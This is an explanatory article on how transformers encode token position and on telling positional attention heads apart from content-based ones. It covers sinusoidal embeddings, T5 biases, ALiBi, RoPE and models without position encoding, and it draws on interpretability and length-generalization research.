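# When attention patterns reflect positional priors rather than learned reasoning

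## How attention is computed and where position enters

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and moves information between them through an operation called attention. For each token, attention computes a set of weights that determine how much each token in the text contributes to that token's new representation. An attention map is a grid of these weights, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it.

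People have looked for meaning in these maps from the start. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and remarked that many of its attention heads, the units that each produce one map, seemed to behave in ways related to syntax and meaning. A recent mathematical monograph, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), still lists some interpretability as an advantage of attention, on the grounds that the weights show which positions matter to each computation.

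Suppose that in one head's attention map for "The dog barks", the row for "barks" has most of its weight on "dog". The head may link verbs to their subjects, or it may attend to the previous token in every text, regardless of grammar. This map alone can't show which, because "dog" is both the subject of "barks" and the word just before it. In "The dog by the gates barks", a head that links verbs to their subjects would put most of the weight on "dog", while a head that attends to the previous token would put it on "gates". If the head is attending to the previous token regardless of grammar, the pattern comes from a positional prior, meaning the attention a head would give each position if the content of the tokens made no difference.

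Several parts of the network can produce such a prior, and finding them means going through the computation.

### From token vectors to attention weights

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a learned table. The list had 768 entries in GPT-1 and has 16,384 in the largest Llama 3 model, according to Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every component reads from it, so a head in layer ten can use whatever layer two added. After a layer or two, the vector at "barks" therefore holds a good deal more than the word itself, possibly including its position in the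 text.

A layer contains several heads, each with its own learned matrices. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The usual gloss is that the query stands for the information a position needs, the key for what a position has to offer, and the value for what it hands over. That is a metaphor for three matrix multiplications. The head then compares the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way:

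$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

This number is the attention score (papers often say "logit"), and $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The division keeps the scores from growing too large. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, and that very large scores would make the gradients in the next step too small to learn from.

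A model that learns to predict the next token must not draw on tokens that come later, since it could then copy the answer. The causal mask enforces this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ is greater than $i$. A softmax then turns the remaining scores of each row into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Suppose the query at "barks" scores 0 with "The", 2 with "dog" and 1 with "barks" itself. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The weights in a row always sum to 1, so a head assigns the full weight even when no token in the text is useful. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so adding 5 to all three scores would change nothing. The weights don't show whether the 2 came from a good match between a verb and a noun or from a bonus of 2 for being one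 token back.

Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values, passes it through one more learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens an attention head draws on is separable from what it takes from them. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens it draws on, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes. An attention map shows only the former, so a token with a weight of 0.67 looks important even if its value vector is tiny and it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

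All this happens in every head of every layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, so a single text yields 9,216 attention maps. Feed-forward layers between the attention steps process each token separately and move no information between positions.

### Five ways to handle position

Apart from the mask, nothing in these formulas depends on where a token stands. Without the mask the computation is blind to order, a fact that Li (2026), in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes as

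$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$$

where $X$ holds the token vectors and $P$ is any reshuffling of them. Shuffle the input and the same outputs come back in shuffled order. A model such as BERT, in which every token may attend to every other, would then treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same bag of words. Designers have dealt with this in several ways, and the ways differ in how much they settle before training begins.

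The oldest is the absolute position embedding. The model adds a vector $p_i$ for position $i$ to the vector $e_i$ of the token that stands there, before the first layer: $x_i = e_i + p_i$. In the version that Vaswani and colleagues preferred, sines and cosines of different wavelengths supply the entries:

$$p_{i,2r} = \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2r/d}}\right), \qquad p_{i,2r+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2r/d}}\right)$$

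Here $d$ is the length of the token vector and $r$ numbers the pairs of entries. The alternative is a learned table with one vector per position, as in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Such a table has no entry for any position beyond the longest training text. Either way, multiplying out the score of a first-layer head gives four terms:

$$\sqrt{d_h}\, s_{ij} = (W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K e_j) + (W_Q e_i)\cdot(W_K p_j) + (W_Q p_i)\cdot(W_K e_j) + (W_Q p_i)\cdot(W_K p_j)$$

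The first term depends only on the two tokens, the middle two each combine a token with a position, and the last depends only on the two positions, so it is the same for any text. Sinusoidal position vectors are fixed, but a head's preference among positions is still learned through $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which transform those vectors. Shifting by a set number of tokens rotates the sinusoidal vectors, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, training can produce matrices that favour a particular offset, such as one token back.

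The T5 models of 2020 leave the token vectors alone and add a number straight to the score:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + b_{h,\,\beta(i-j)}$$

The function $\beta$ sorts distances into fixed buckets, and each head $h$ learns one bias $b$ per bucket. (T5 also drops the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.) In the one-directional version that Xiao and Zhu describe, half of the buckets hold a single distance each, the rest grow wider on a logarithmic scale, and the last one takes everything past a set maximum. With 32 buckets, distances 0 to 15 each have their own bias. A head's distance preferences are easiest to find in this scheme because the biases are model parameters and can be read without running any text. An earlier, more complicated scheme by Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani adds a learned distance vector to the key. The query multiplies that vector, so a head can prefer the token two places back for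 some words and not for others.

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, replaced the learned biases with a straight line. Their method is attention with linear biases, or ALiBi:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} - m_h\,(i-j)$$

Each head has its own slope $m_h$, which stays fixed during training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Training can change only the first term, which must outweigh the penalty for a distant token to get much attention. In their textbook, Xiao and Zhu divide the penalty by $\sqrt{d_h}$ along with the first term, whereas Press and colleagues leave the penalty undivided. For a head with $d_h = 64$, this makes the textbook's penalty eight times smaller.

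Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, is due to Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It is also the method that most readers will meet in practice: *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it the most common choice for standard multi-head attention. RoPE adds nothing. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair number $r$ turns by $\theta_r = b^{-2r/d_h}$ radians per token, where the base $b$ was originally 10,000. Write $R_i$ for the whole set of rotations at position $i$. Undoing a turn of $i$ steps and then making one of $j$ steps leaves a turn of $j-i$ steps, so

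$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Both absolute positions have dropped out and only the distance remains. It helps to look at what a single pair contributes to the dot product. If the two arrows have lengths $|q|$ and $|k|$ and stand at an angle $\varphi$ to each other before any rotation, the contribution is

$$|q|\,|k|\,\cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\,\theta_r\big)$$

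The token vectors determine the lengths and $\varphi$, the distance shifts the angle, and the cosine combines the two, so the score has no separate positional term like the ones in T5 and ALiBi. The fastest pair completes a rotation about every 6 tokens, while the slowest, in a head with $d_h = 128$, takes roughly 54,000. Su and colleagues say that the link between tokens weakens with distance, but Li correctly adds that cosines oscillate, so a given query and key won't necessarily score lower at a greater distance. The angles are fixed in advance, but training shapes $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If training makes some pairs nearly the same for all tokens, their cosines add up to much the same curve over distance on any text. Some heads come to attend a fixed number of tokens back in this way.

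The last option is to add nothing at all and keep the plain score $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) credits Haviv and colleagues with the discovery, in 2022, that language models can work this way. The causal mask makes it possible, because the token at position $i$ has exactly $i$ tokens to attend to. Imagine a head that spreads its attention evenly, and a text that opens with a special start token whose value vector is unlike all others. That token gets a weight of 1 in the first row, 1/2 in the second and $1/i$ in row $i$, so its share in the head's output gives away the position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that some setting of the weights lets the first layer recover absolute positions. They also proved that later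 layers can then produce scores of the form

$$q_i \cdot k_j = f_{\mathrm{cnt}}(q_i, k_j) + f_{\mathrm{rel}}(i-j)$$

with one part for content and one for distance, much as in T5. These are existence proofs and don't say what training will find. But they do rule out a tempting shortcut, which is to assume that a model without position encoding has no positional patterns. Only the mask is fixed here, and whatever else the model does with position it has to learn.

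Most open models since 2022 use RoPE, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, while BLOOM uses ALiBi. Newer designs are harder to classify. According to Li, GLM-5 applies the rotation to 64 dimensions and leaves another 192 unrotated. Kimi K3 has no explicit encoding in the queries and keys of its full attention layers. It tracks order through other layers, in which older information decays step by step. GPT-4's developer has disclosed nothing about how the model encodes position, so outsiders can't tell which of these formulas produced its attention maps.

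### What a circuit is

Researchers who study attention maps are usually looking for a circuit, a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example, from Elhage and colleagues' analysis of very small attention-only transformers, involves two heads in different layers.

Suppose a text mentions "Priya Raman" and later "Priya" again, where each name is one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, so at "Raman" it adds information to the residual stream that the previous token was "Priya". In a later layer, an induction head builds its keys from this information. At the second "Priya", its query matches the key of any token that came right after an earlier "Priya". The head therefore attends to "Raman", copies it, and raises the probability that "Raman" comes next. When the current token has not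 occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

A positional attention pattern can be a working part of a computation on content. The previous-token head is about as positional as a head can be, and its attention map is a stripe just below the diagonal whatever the text is about. But the induction head depends on it to find the right token, and Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who overlooks this link will misunderstand what the previous-token head is for.

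It is just as easy to mistake token matching for a positional pattern. When a model reads a list of 50 different tokens twice in a row, the induction head attends from each token in the second copy to the token after its earlier occurrence, which is always 49 places back. Its attention map therefore shows a straight diagonal stripe. The head produces this stripe by matching tokens, but a head that attends 49 tokens back in any text would produce the same one.

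The shape of an attention pattern is therefore weak evidence of how the head produced it. A link from a verb to its subject can come from a head that tends to attend one token back, and a stripe at a fixed distance can come from a head that matches names. Before treating either as evidence of a content-based circuit, one has to know whether the pattern depends on what the tokens are or would appear on any text of the same length.

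## What makes a head positional, and what counts as built in

One can test whether an attention pattern depends on what the tokens are by moving the tokens and checking whether the attention moves with them. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into two exact definitions in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*.

### Shuffling the keys

Take a query at position $n$, and write $s(k,j)$ for the attention score it would give the vector of token $k$ if that vector stood at position $j$. In the text as written every token stands in its own place, so the head computes $s(1,1)$, $s(2,2)$ and so on. Now let a permutation $\pi$ shuffle the tokens before the query, while the query itself stays put. The head is positional on this text if, for every shuffle and every position $j$ before the query,

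$$s(\pi(j),\,j) = s(j,\,j)$$

A position then gets the same score whichever token stands there. The head is symbolic if instead

$$s(j,\,\pi(j)) = s(j,\,j)$$

so that each token keeps its score wherever it goes.

In the earlier example, "The dog barks", the query at "barks" scored 0 with "The" and 2 with "dog". The three heads below all produce those scores and give different ones only when "The" and "dog" swap places.

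| Head | Before: "The" at 1 | Before: "dog" at 2 | After: "dog" at 1 | After: "The" at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Symbolic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Half and half | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three heads have identical attention maps on the original sentence, but their maps differ after "The" and "dog" are swapped. The positional head gives 2 points to the token just before the query, so "The" gets the attention weight of 0.67 that "dog" had. The symbolic head gives 2 points to "dog" wherever it appears, so "dog" keeps its weight. The half-and-half head gives one point for position and one for being "dog", so after the swap "The" and "dog" get one point each. Since "barks" also scores 1 with itself, all three weights become 1/3.

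Both definitions apply to a head at a given query in a given text. For example, a RoPE head is positional on any text whose key vectors are all the same, because then only the rotation differs between positions. A head without position encoding is symbolic on every text. Many heads are neither, such as an ALiBi head that matches tokens and also penalizes distance.

### Why a focused head cannot be both

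A head can be positional and symbolic at once only if it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. To prove this, Urrutia and colleagues measure how far a head departs from each behaviour. Let $V_{\text{pos}}$ be the average of $(s(\pi(j),j)-s(j,j))^2$ over all shuffles and positions, and $V_{\text{sym}}$ the average of $(s(j,\pi(j))-s(j,j))^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \le V_{\text{pos}} + V_{\text{sym}}$$

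where $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is the variance of the scores that the query gives the tokens before it. If both departures are zero, the variance is zero too, the scores are all equal, and the softmax turns them into equal weights.

If a head is both positional and symbolic, replacing "The" at position 1 with "dog" doesn't change the score because the head is positional, and then moving "dog" to position 2 doesn't change it because the head is symbolic. "The" at position 1 and "dog" at position 2 must therefore have equal scores, and the same is true of any other pair of tokens. The full proof averages over all pairs and uses the inequality $(x-y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$ to cover heads that are only nearly positional or nearly symbolic.

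In the example, the scores 0 and 2 have variance 1. The positional head has $V_{\text{pos}}=0$ and $V_{\text{sym}}=2$, and the symbolic head has the reverse. The averages include the shuffle that leaves everything in place. For the half-and-half head, both values are 0.5 and add up to exactly 1, so the bound is tight.

### Scoring heads in trained models

Twenty tokens before a query can be ordered in more than $10^{18}$ ways, so in practice the researchers swap blocks of text. Suppose a head gives the tokens of one block an average attention weight of 0.30 and those of another 0.02. If the weights at those two positions are still 0.30 and 0.02 after the swap, the attention stayed where it was. If they are 0.02 and 0.30, it followed the text. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the new pair of weights and the old pair, and the symbolic score is the similarity between the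 new pair and the old pair reversed. Both are averages over many swaps, and swaps between blocks with very different weights count for more.

These scores need careful interpretation. In the example, a purely positional head gets a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.13. A head that has a weight of 0.16 in both places after the swap gets 0.75 on both scores, even though its attention was very uneven before the swap. Two high scores can therefore mean either even attention or a mixture of behaviours. Because attention weights are never negative, at least one score in this example is always 0.75 or higher.

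Urrutia and colleagues applied the method to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 26 layers of 8 heads. The prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, in sentences like "Alice likes the color Red", and then asked for one person's colour. Heads in early layers tended to score high on position, and heads in late layers were more symbolic. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, which the researchers take as strong support for their theorem. But some of that correlation comes from the measure itself, because when a swap involves a heavily attended block and one that gets little attention, a head with one score near 1 must have the other near 0.

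The profile also changed with the question. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the prompt asked about the first person in the list, but positional behaviour gradually took over as the person in question moved toward the end. "Positional head" is therefore shorthand for how a head behaves on a certain kind of text, and the 256 sentences used here are unusual because they all have the same structure.

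A RoPE score is a sum over pairs of entries, each rotating at its own speed, so one can treat every pair as a small head and score it separately. When scored this way, slowly rotating pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. This fits the formula $\cos(\varphi + (i-j)\,\theta_r)$ from the previous section. If $\theta_r$ is tiny, the distance $i-j$ hardly shifts the angle, so the result depends mainly on the tokens, through $\varphi$. If $\theta_r$ is larger, even a few tokens of distance shift the angle a lot.

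For the fastest pairs, some heads scored high on both measures and spread their attention almost evenly. Averaging over blocks may contribute to this, because the fastest pair completes a rotation about every six tokens, roughly the length of one sentence in the prompt. The first head of layer 12 also scored high on both, but because most of the length of its key vectors lies in slow pairs and some in intermediate ones.

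To test whether rotation speed controls a head's behaviour, the researchers trained one-layer models with a single head and a single rotation speed. In the Index task, the last token is a number, and the model must return the symbol at that position. In the Retrieval task, the last token is a symbol, and the model must return the number that comes with it. Slow rotation ruined performance on Index, and fast rotation ruined performance on Retrieval. Because the researchers set the speed themselves, this is better evidence than the Gemma profile, which is only a correlation. They also proved that a one-layer model with a symbolic head can't solve Index, and that one with a positional head can't solve Retrieval unless the layers after the head solve it instead. Finding the later of two occurrences of a symbol requires some positional and some symbolic behaviour, and a head with two rotation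 speeds can do it.

### Three meanings of "hardwired"

People often call positional patterns hardwired, and they can mean three different things by it.

Some parts of the computation are fixed by design, such as the causal mask, ALiBi's slopes and RoPE's angles. They don't always determine the attention pattern, since the distance a RoPE head attends to most also depends on its learned matrices.

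Other patterns appear in an untrained network with random weights. They result from how the network's parts fit together, though no designer specified them in a formula, and training may strengthen or remove them. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace one candidate, a bias toward early tokens, to the causal mask in models without position encoding.

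Other patterns are learned in training but hardly depend on the text. Diagonal heads, which attend mostly to the token a fixed number of places back, are the clearest case. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) reports that these heads keep their pattern on prompts unlike anything in training, because their queries and keys are nearly identical for all tokens.

A pattern that survives a switch to random words could be any of these. Surviving the switch shows that it doesn't come from reading the text, but not that it existed before training. Testing that requires running the same architecture with untrained weights, where a built-in prior will show up but a learned positional prior won't.

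### When the token vector carries its own position

A head without position encoding is symbolic by definition, yet it can still prefer recent tokens. The definition is based on shuffling the vectors that reach the head, and after the first layer those vectors may already contain some information about their original positions.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, recovered absolute positions using probes, small models trained to predict a property from the hidden vectors. The positional information builds up over the first few layers. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that position also leaves a trace in how similar the vectors of nearby tokens become, but they tested this only on sequences of about 30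 tokens.

The effect turns out to be stronger in hybrid models, which alternate between two sorts of layer. In the local layers a token attends only to a short window of recent tokens, while in the global layers it can attend to everything before it, without any position encoding. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain what happens. ("NoPE" stands for no position encoding.) At the start of training a local head averages its window roughly evenly. With a window of $w = 64$, two neighbouring tokens average over 63 of the same vectors, tokens two apart share 62, and tokens 64 apart share none. The similarity of their outputs at distance $d$ is therefore about

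$$1 - \frac{d}{w} \quad \text{for } d \le w$$

and close to zero beyond that, however long the text. A head that averages over the whole text loses this signal. At position 1,000 it shares 99% of its vectors with a token ten places back, so near and somewhat less near look the same.

They then trained models of up to 350 million parameters and tracked both the token vectors and the attention scores. Nearby vectors were already similar when the weights were random, but the global layers' attention scores barely favored recent tokens, because random $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are as likely to reverse the similarity as to pass it on. The preference for recent tokens emerged early in training, as the matrices aligned with the similarity. A single attention pattern can thus be partly built in and partly learned.

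Whether such a head counts as symbolic or positional depends on the test. Swapping two of its key vectors moves the attention with them, because each vector carries its traces of position, so the head looks symbolic. If the words of the prompt are shuffled instead and the whole model is run again, the early layers produce new traces of position. The head still attends more to recent tokens, so it looks positional. The two tests agree in the first layer of a model without position embeddings, but they can disagree completely in deeper layers. "Symbolic" in the strict sense means only that the score depends on the vector, which can contain information about position as well as the word.

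Heads can even match position as a label, the way they match content. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) gave models lists of 20 objects in boxes and asked which box held a certain object. They copied internal vectors from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then used the resulting answer to tell whether the model had stored the object's place in the list, the object itself, or the box. When a model retrieves by place, an earlier step writes something like "third in the list" into the answer's vector, and a later step searches for that label. A head that performs this search could be mistaken for symbolic, although the model is retrieving by position.

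How much a model relies on retrieving by place depends on its architecture. Among 22 open models, the 13 with RoPE in every layer retrieved by place more often, relative to the other two methods, than the 9 that vary the encoding between layers. The margin was slim (a ratio of at least 0.59 against at most 0.53), and the model families differ in many other ways. A controlled comparison of 665-million-parameter models with otherwise identical training is more convincing. The ratio was 0.30 with RoPE in every layer and 0.14 with RoPE only in local layers. Adding local layers while keeping RoPE everywhere didn't lower the ratio. A probe identified an item's place in the list 94.8% of the time in the model with RoPE in every layer and 82.7% in the model with RoPE only in local layers, while it identified the object about 99% of the time in both.

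*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) studies encoders, which have no causal mask. It reports that a probe explained 99% of the variance in absolute position in the early layers when the model used absolute position embeddings, but never more than 32% when it used RoPE.

Losing the place labels hurts performance on some tasks. Enouen and Galhotra tested the same controlled models on picking out one of four keys that shared two of their four words. The full RoPE model succeeded 84.6% of the time and the model with confined RoPE 57.4%. When the task was to return several values for one key, the full RoPE model succeeded 35.0% of the time and the confined model 80.8%.

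### Positional heads that do the reasoning

Positional attention can be part of reasoning, as two tasks in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) show. In the number task, the last token gives the number of steps to count back. The model repeats this from each number it lands on until it reaches a letter. In "f k t 3 4 2", it goes from 2 to 3 and from 3 to "f", the answer. The letter task has the same structure, but each step identifies the next token by name instead of by distance. In "a4 c2 h7 dc ba gd", the final "d" leads to "dc", whose "c" leads to the answer, "c2".

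The researchers trained a separate small transformer on each task, with 12 layers, RoPE and one head per layer. The sequences had 17 tokens and required one to four hops. Before training, every head scored high on both position and symbol and spread its attention almost evenly. By the time accuracy peaked, each head was clearly either positional or symbolic. The model for the letter task had only symbolic heads, while the model for the number task had both kinds and used the positional heads to perform the hops.

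In "f k t 3 4 2", the model resolves the last link of the chain first. In the first layer, the head at "3" attends three tokens back and copies "f". The head at "2" attends two tokens back, but that position holds a number, so it copies nothing. In the next layer it attends to the same position, which now holds "f", and copies that. Symbolic heads in the remaining layers keep the answer in place. The head at "3" attends three tokens back because all keys point in nearly the same direction, and the query for the number 3 is initially rotated by the amount that RoPE cancels at that distance.

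This also explains why the number model learned one hop first, then two, three and four, as more positional heads formed. The letter model learned all four at about the same time, once its last layer had become symbolic. The evidence linking clear-cut heads to accuracy is mostly their timing, because the researchers trained only one model per task and didn't test the effect of removing a head. But they also proved that a purely symbolic head can't carry out the counting step in a one-layer model.

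These counting heads are fully positional by the definition, since shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change their scores. But the definition holds the query fixed, and changing the final 2 to a 3 moves the attention one place further back. A positional head can therefore depend on the text. Its pattern comes entirely from a positional prior only if it also ignores the query's content.

The two models differed most on longer texts. The researchers put extra symbols in front of the sequence, which the model could safely ignore. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, while the number model hardly coped with any extra length. The paper's explanation is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. For a counting head with a single rotation speed and a text of $n$ tokens, that gap is at most

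$$\frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

because among $n+1$ rotation angles on a circle, two must lie within $2\pi/n$ of each other, and the head can then barely tell a wrong distance from the right one. The bound is 0.07 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100. For a lookup head at the trained model's slow rotation speed, the corresponding bound is still 0.13 at 100 tokens. The formulas get the direction right but not the numbers: the same bound for the lookup head drops to zero near 290 tokens, where the trained letter model was still doing well.

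One-hop versions of the tasks gave a similar picture in commercial models with reasoning switched off. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Tokens to search | GPT 5.4: number | GPT 5.4: letter | GPT 5.5: number | GPT 5.5: letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7: number | Claude Sonnet 3.7: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
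| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

These results are suggestive at best, partly because nobody examined these models' attention. The researchers also kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16 and set no such requirement for the number task, so selection partly explains any higher starting scores on letters. The steep fall in scores with length is harder to attribute to selection, especially for GPT 5.4, which began with nearly equal scores on the two tasks.

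Positional heads can work on long texts. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) proved that a single head whose scores depend only on distance, with one highest peak, carries over to longer texts if the task always needs the same distance. It fails if the distance grows with the text, as it does in copying the first half of a sequence into the second. They then trained small models on sequences of up to 20 tokens and tested them on up to 80, with 35 combinations of position encoding and task. In one-layer, one-head models, 6 combinations generalized, exactly those for which a calculation without any model training had predicted perfect transfer.

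By this account, a previous-token head should work in a text of any length. The number task is harder because one head has to attend at many different distances, depending on the query. Han and colleagues leave out tasks in which the target depends on a token's content, so their theorem doesn't establish whether a better-trained counting head could do the number task.

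## ALiBi: a distance penalty fixed in advance

ALiBi's positional prior is the easiest to study, because each head's fixed slope determines it completely. For a layer with 16 heads, Press and colleagues set the slopes to $2^{-0.5}, 2^{-1}, 2^{-1.5}$ and so on down to $2^{-8}$, or from 0.707 to 0.0039. In general, head number $h$ of $n$ has the slope

$$m_h = 2^{-8h/n}$$

The last head therefore always has a slope of 1/256, and a layer with more heads fits more slopes into nearly the same range.

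Press and colleagues chose these slopes by experiment rather than from any deep theory, trying about ten sets by hand and keeping the best. Sets with slopes between 0 and 1, mostly close to 0, worked well, and random slopes sometimes did too. They also tried learning the slopes during training, but those models did worse on texts longer than the ones they were trained on. They chose the final set through experiments on Wikipedia articles and reused it unchanged on books and on 461 gigabytes of mostly web text.

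### What each head does when content is equal

Suppose that every token in a row has the same content term, so that only the penalty affects the weights. In a long text, the token $d$ places back then gets the attention weight

$$a_d = (1 - e^{-m})\, e^{-md}$$

Each step back multiplies the weight by $e^{-m}$. At a slope of 0.5 that factor is 0.61, and the last five tokens, including the current one, get 0.393, 0.239, 0.145, 0.088 and 0.053, or about 92% of the total. At a slope of 1/256 the weight falls by only 0.4% per token and takes 177 tokens to halve. Six of the 16 heads show the range:

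| Slope | Weight on the current token | Tokens until the weight halves | Recent tokens that get 90% of the weight | Penalty 100 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 4 | 70.7 |
| 1/2 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 5 | 50 |
| 1/4 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 1/16 | 0.06 | 11 | 37 | 6.3 |
| 1/64 | 0.016 | 44 | 148 | 1.6 |
| 1/256 | 0.004 | 177 | 590 | 0.4 |

These curves are purely built-in priors. When content is equal, the steepest head gives the tokens in "The dog barks" weights of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.58, in that order. The subject gets twice the weight of the article, but any three tokens would get the same weights.

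Wolfson and Wagner (2026), in *Positional LSH*, treat the penalty as a fixed factor $e^{-d/\sigma}$ on each content weight, with $\sigma = 1/m$. Suppose a text is divided into blocks of equal length, with the length and starting point drawn at random, and attention is allowed only within a block. If the length follows a certain gamma distribution, the chance that two tokens $d$ places apart share a block is exactly $e^{-d/\sigma}$. The factor is thus an average over many local windows chosen without regard to the text's content. The average block length is 4 tokens at a slope of 1/2 and 512 at a slope of 1/256.

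### How much content it takes to overcome the penalty

A token $d$ places back needs a content term $m \cdot d$ higher than the current token's to get the same attention weight. At a slope of 1/2 and a distance of 20, that difference is 10, or ten standard deviations if the content terms have a variance of 1. Trained heads can produce larger content terms than that, but only when the match is strong.

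To get half of a row's weight, the distant token has to outweigh all the others together. If the others have equal content, its content term must exceed theirs by roughly

$$m d + \ln\frac{1}{1-e^{-m}}$$

The first part comes from distance and the second from competition with other tokens. At a slope of 1/2, the total is 2.4 points for a token three places back, 10.9 for one 20 places back, and 501 for one 1,000 places back. At a slope of 1/256, the totals are 5.6, 5.6 and 9.5. A head with a gentle slope needs a fairly strong match even for a nearby token, because hundreds of other tokens share the head's attention, but distance adds little. A head with a steep slope needs only a weak match to pick out a nearby token, but it can't realistically pick out a distant one.

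In an ALiBi model, the heads that connect distant parts of a text will therefore be among those with gentle slopes. Training determines what those heads attend to, but the designers had already determined which heads could attend over long distances when they set the slopes.

The prior can be useful, particularly when training data is scarce. It builds in a preference for recent tokens that a model could otherwise learn from enough text. Press and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After training on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, their ALiBi model reached 17.60, against 18.67 for the same model with sinusoidal position vectors. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the 461 gigabytes, the advantage disappeared (8.84 against 8.83). Wolfson and Wagner's results fit this pattern. Adding the ALiBi penalty to a small Qwen model trained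 from scratch on Wikipedia text lowered perplexity from 20.2 to 18.9, while fine-tuning the already trained Mistral-7B with it raised perplexity from 6.35 to 6.50.

ALiBi's main advantage was that a model could train on short texts and then handle long ones, but Press and colleagues showed in an appendix that the gains on long texts may have little to do with distant tokens. The usual test cuts a text into separate chunks, so the first tokens of each chunk have almost no context and the model predicts them badly. Longer chunks leave fewer such tokens, which improves the average even if the model makes no use of distant tokens. When they moved the window forward one token at a time, so that every prediction had as much context as the window allowed, the improvement disappeared. For a model trained on 512 tokens, perplexity was 17.98 with a 512-token window and 18.30 with a 3,072-token window.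 The extra 2,560 tokens didn't improve the ALiBi model's predictions, but it still did far better than the sinusoidal model, whose perplexity rose from 18.35 to 360.

### Slopes that resemble linguistic roles

Because each head has its own range, heads can appear to specialize in different grammatical relations. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2024) provides an example. It tests whether a language model predicts human reading times better if its attention to earlier words fades. The model had two layers of four heads, with slopes of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256.

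The mixture of slopes helped. On a measure of fit to 13 sets of reading times, the ALiBi model scored 2,553, compared with 2,149 for the same model with RoPE. With the same slope for all heads, the best score was 2,277. Adding the penalty to the RoPE model only after training lowered its score to 2,088, presumably because its content terms had developed without a penalty to counteract.

Clark and colleagues then measured how much attention weight each head placed on three kinds of link in ten English stories: from a verb to its subject, from a verb to its object, and from a pronoun to the word it refers to. The first two categories also include similar links between other words. For subjects and objects, the steeper a head's slope, the more weight it gave. For pronouns, the head with slope 1/16 gave the most weight in the second layer and roughly tied with the steepest head in the first.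 They conclude that different slopes may help the model track different kinds of dependency.

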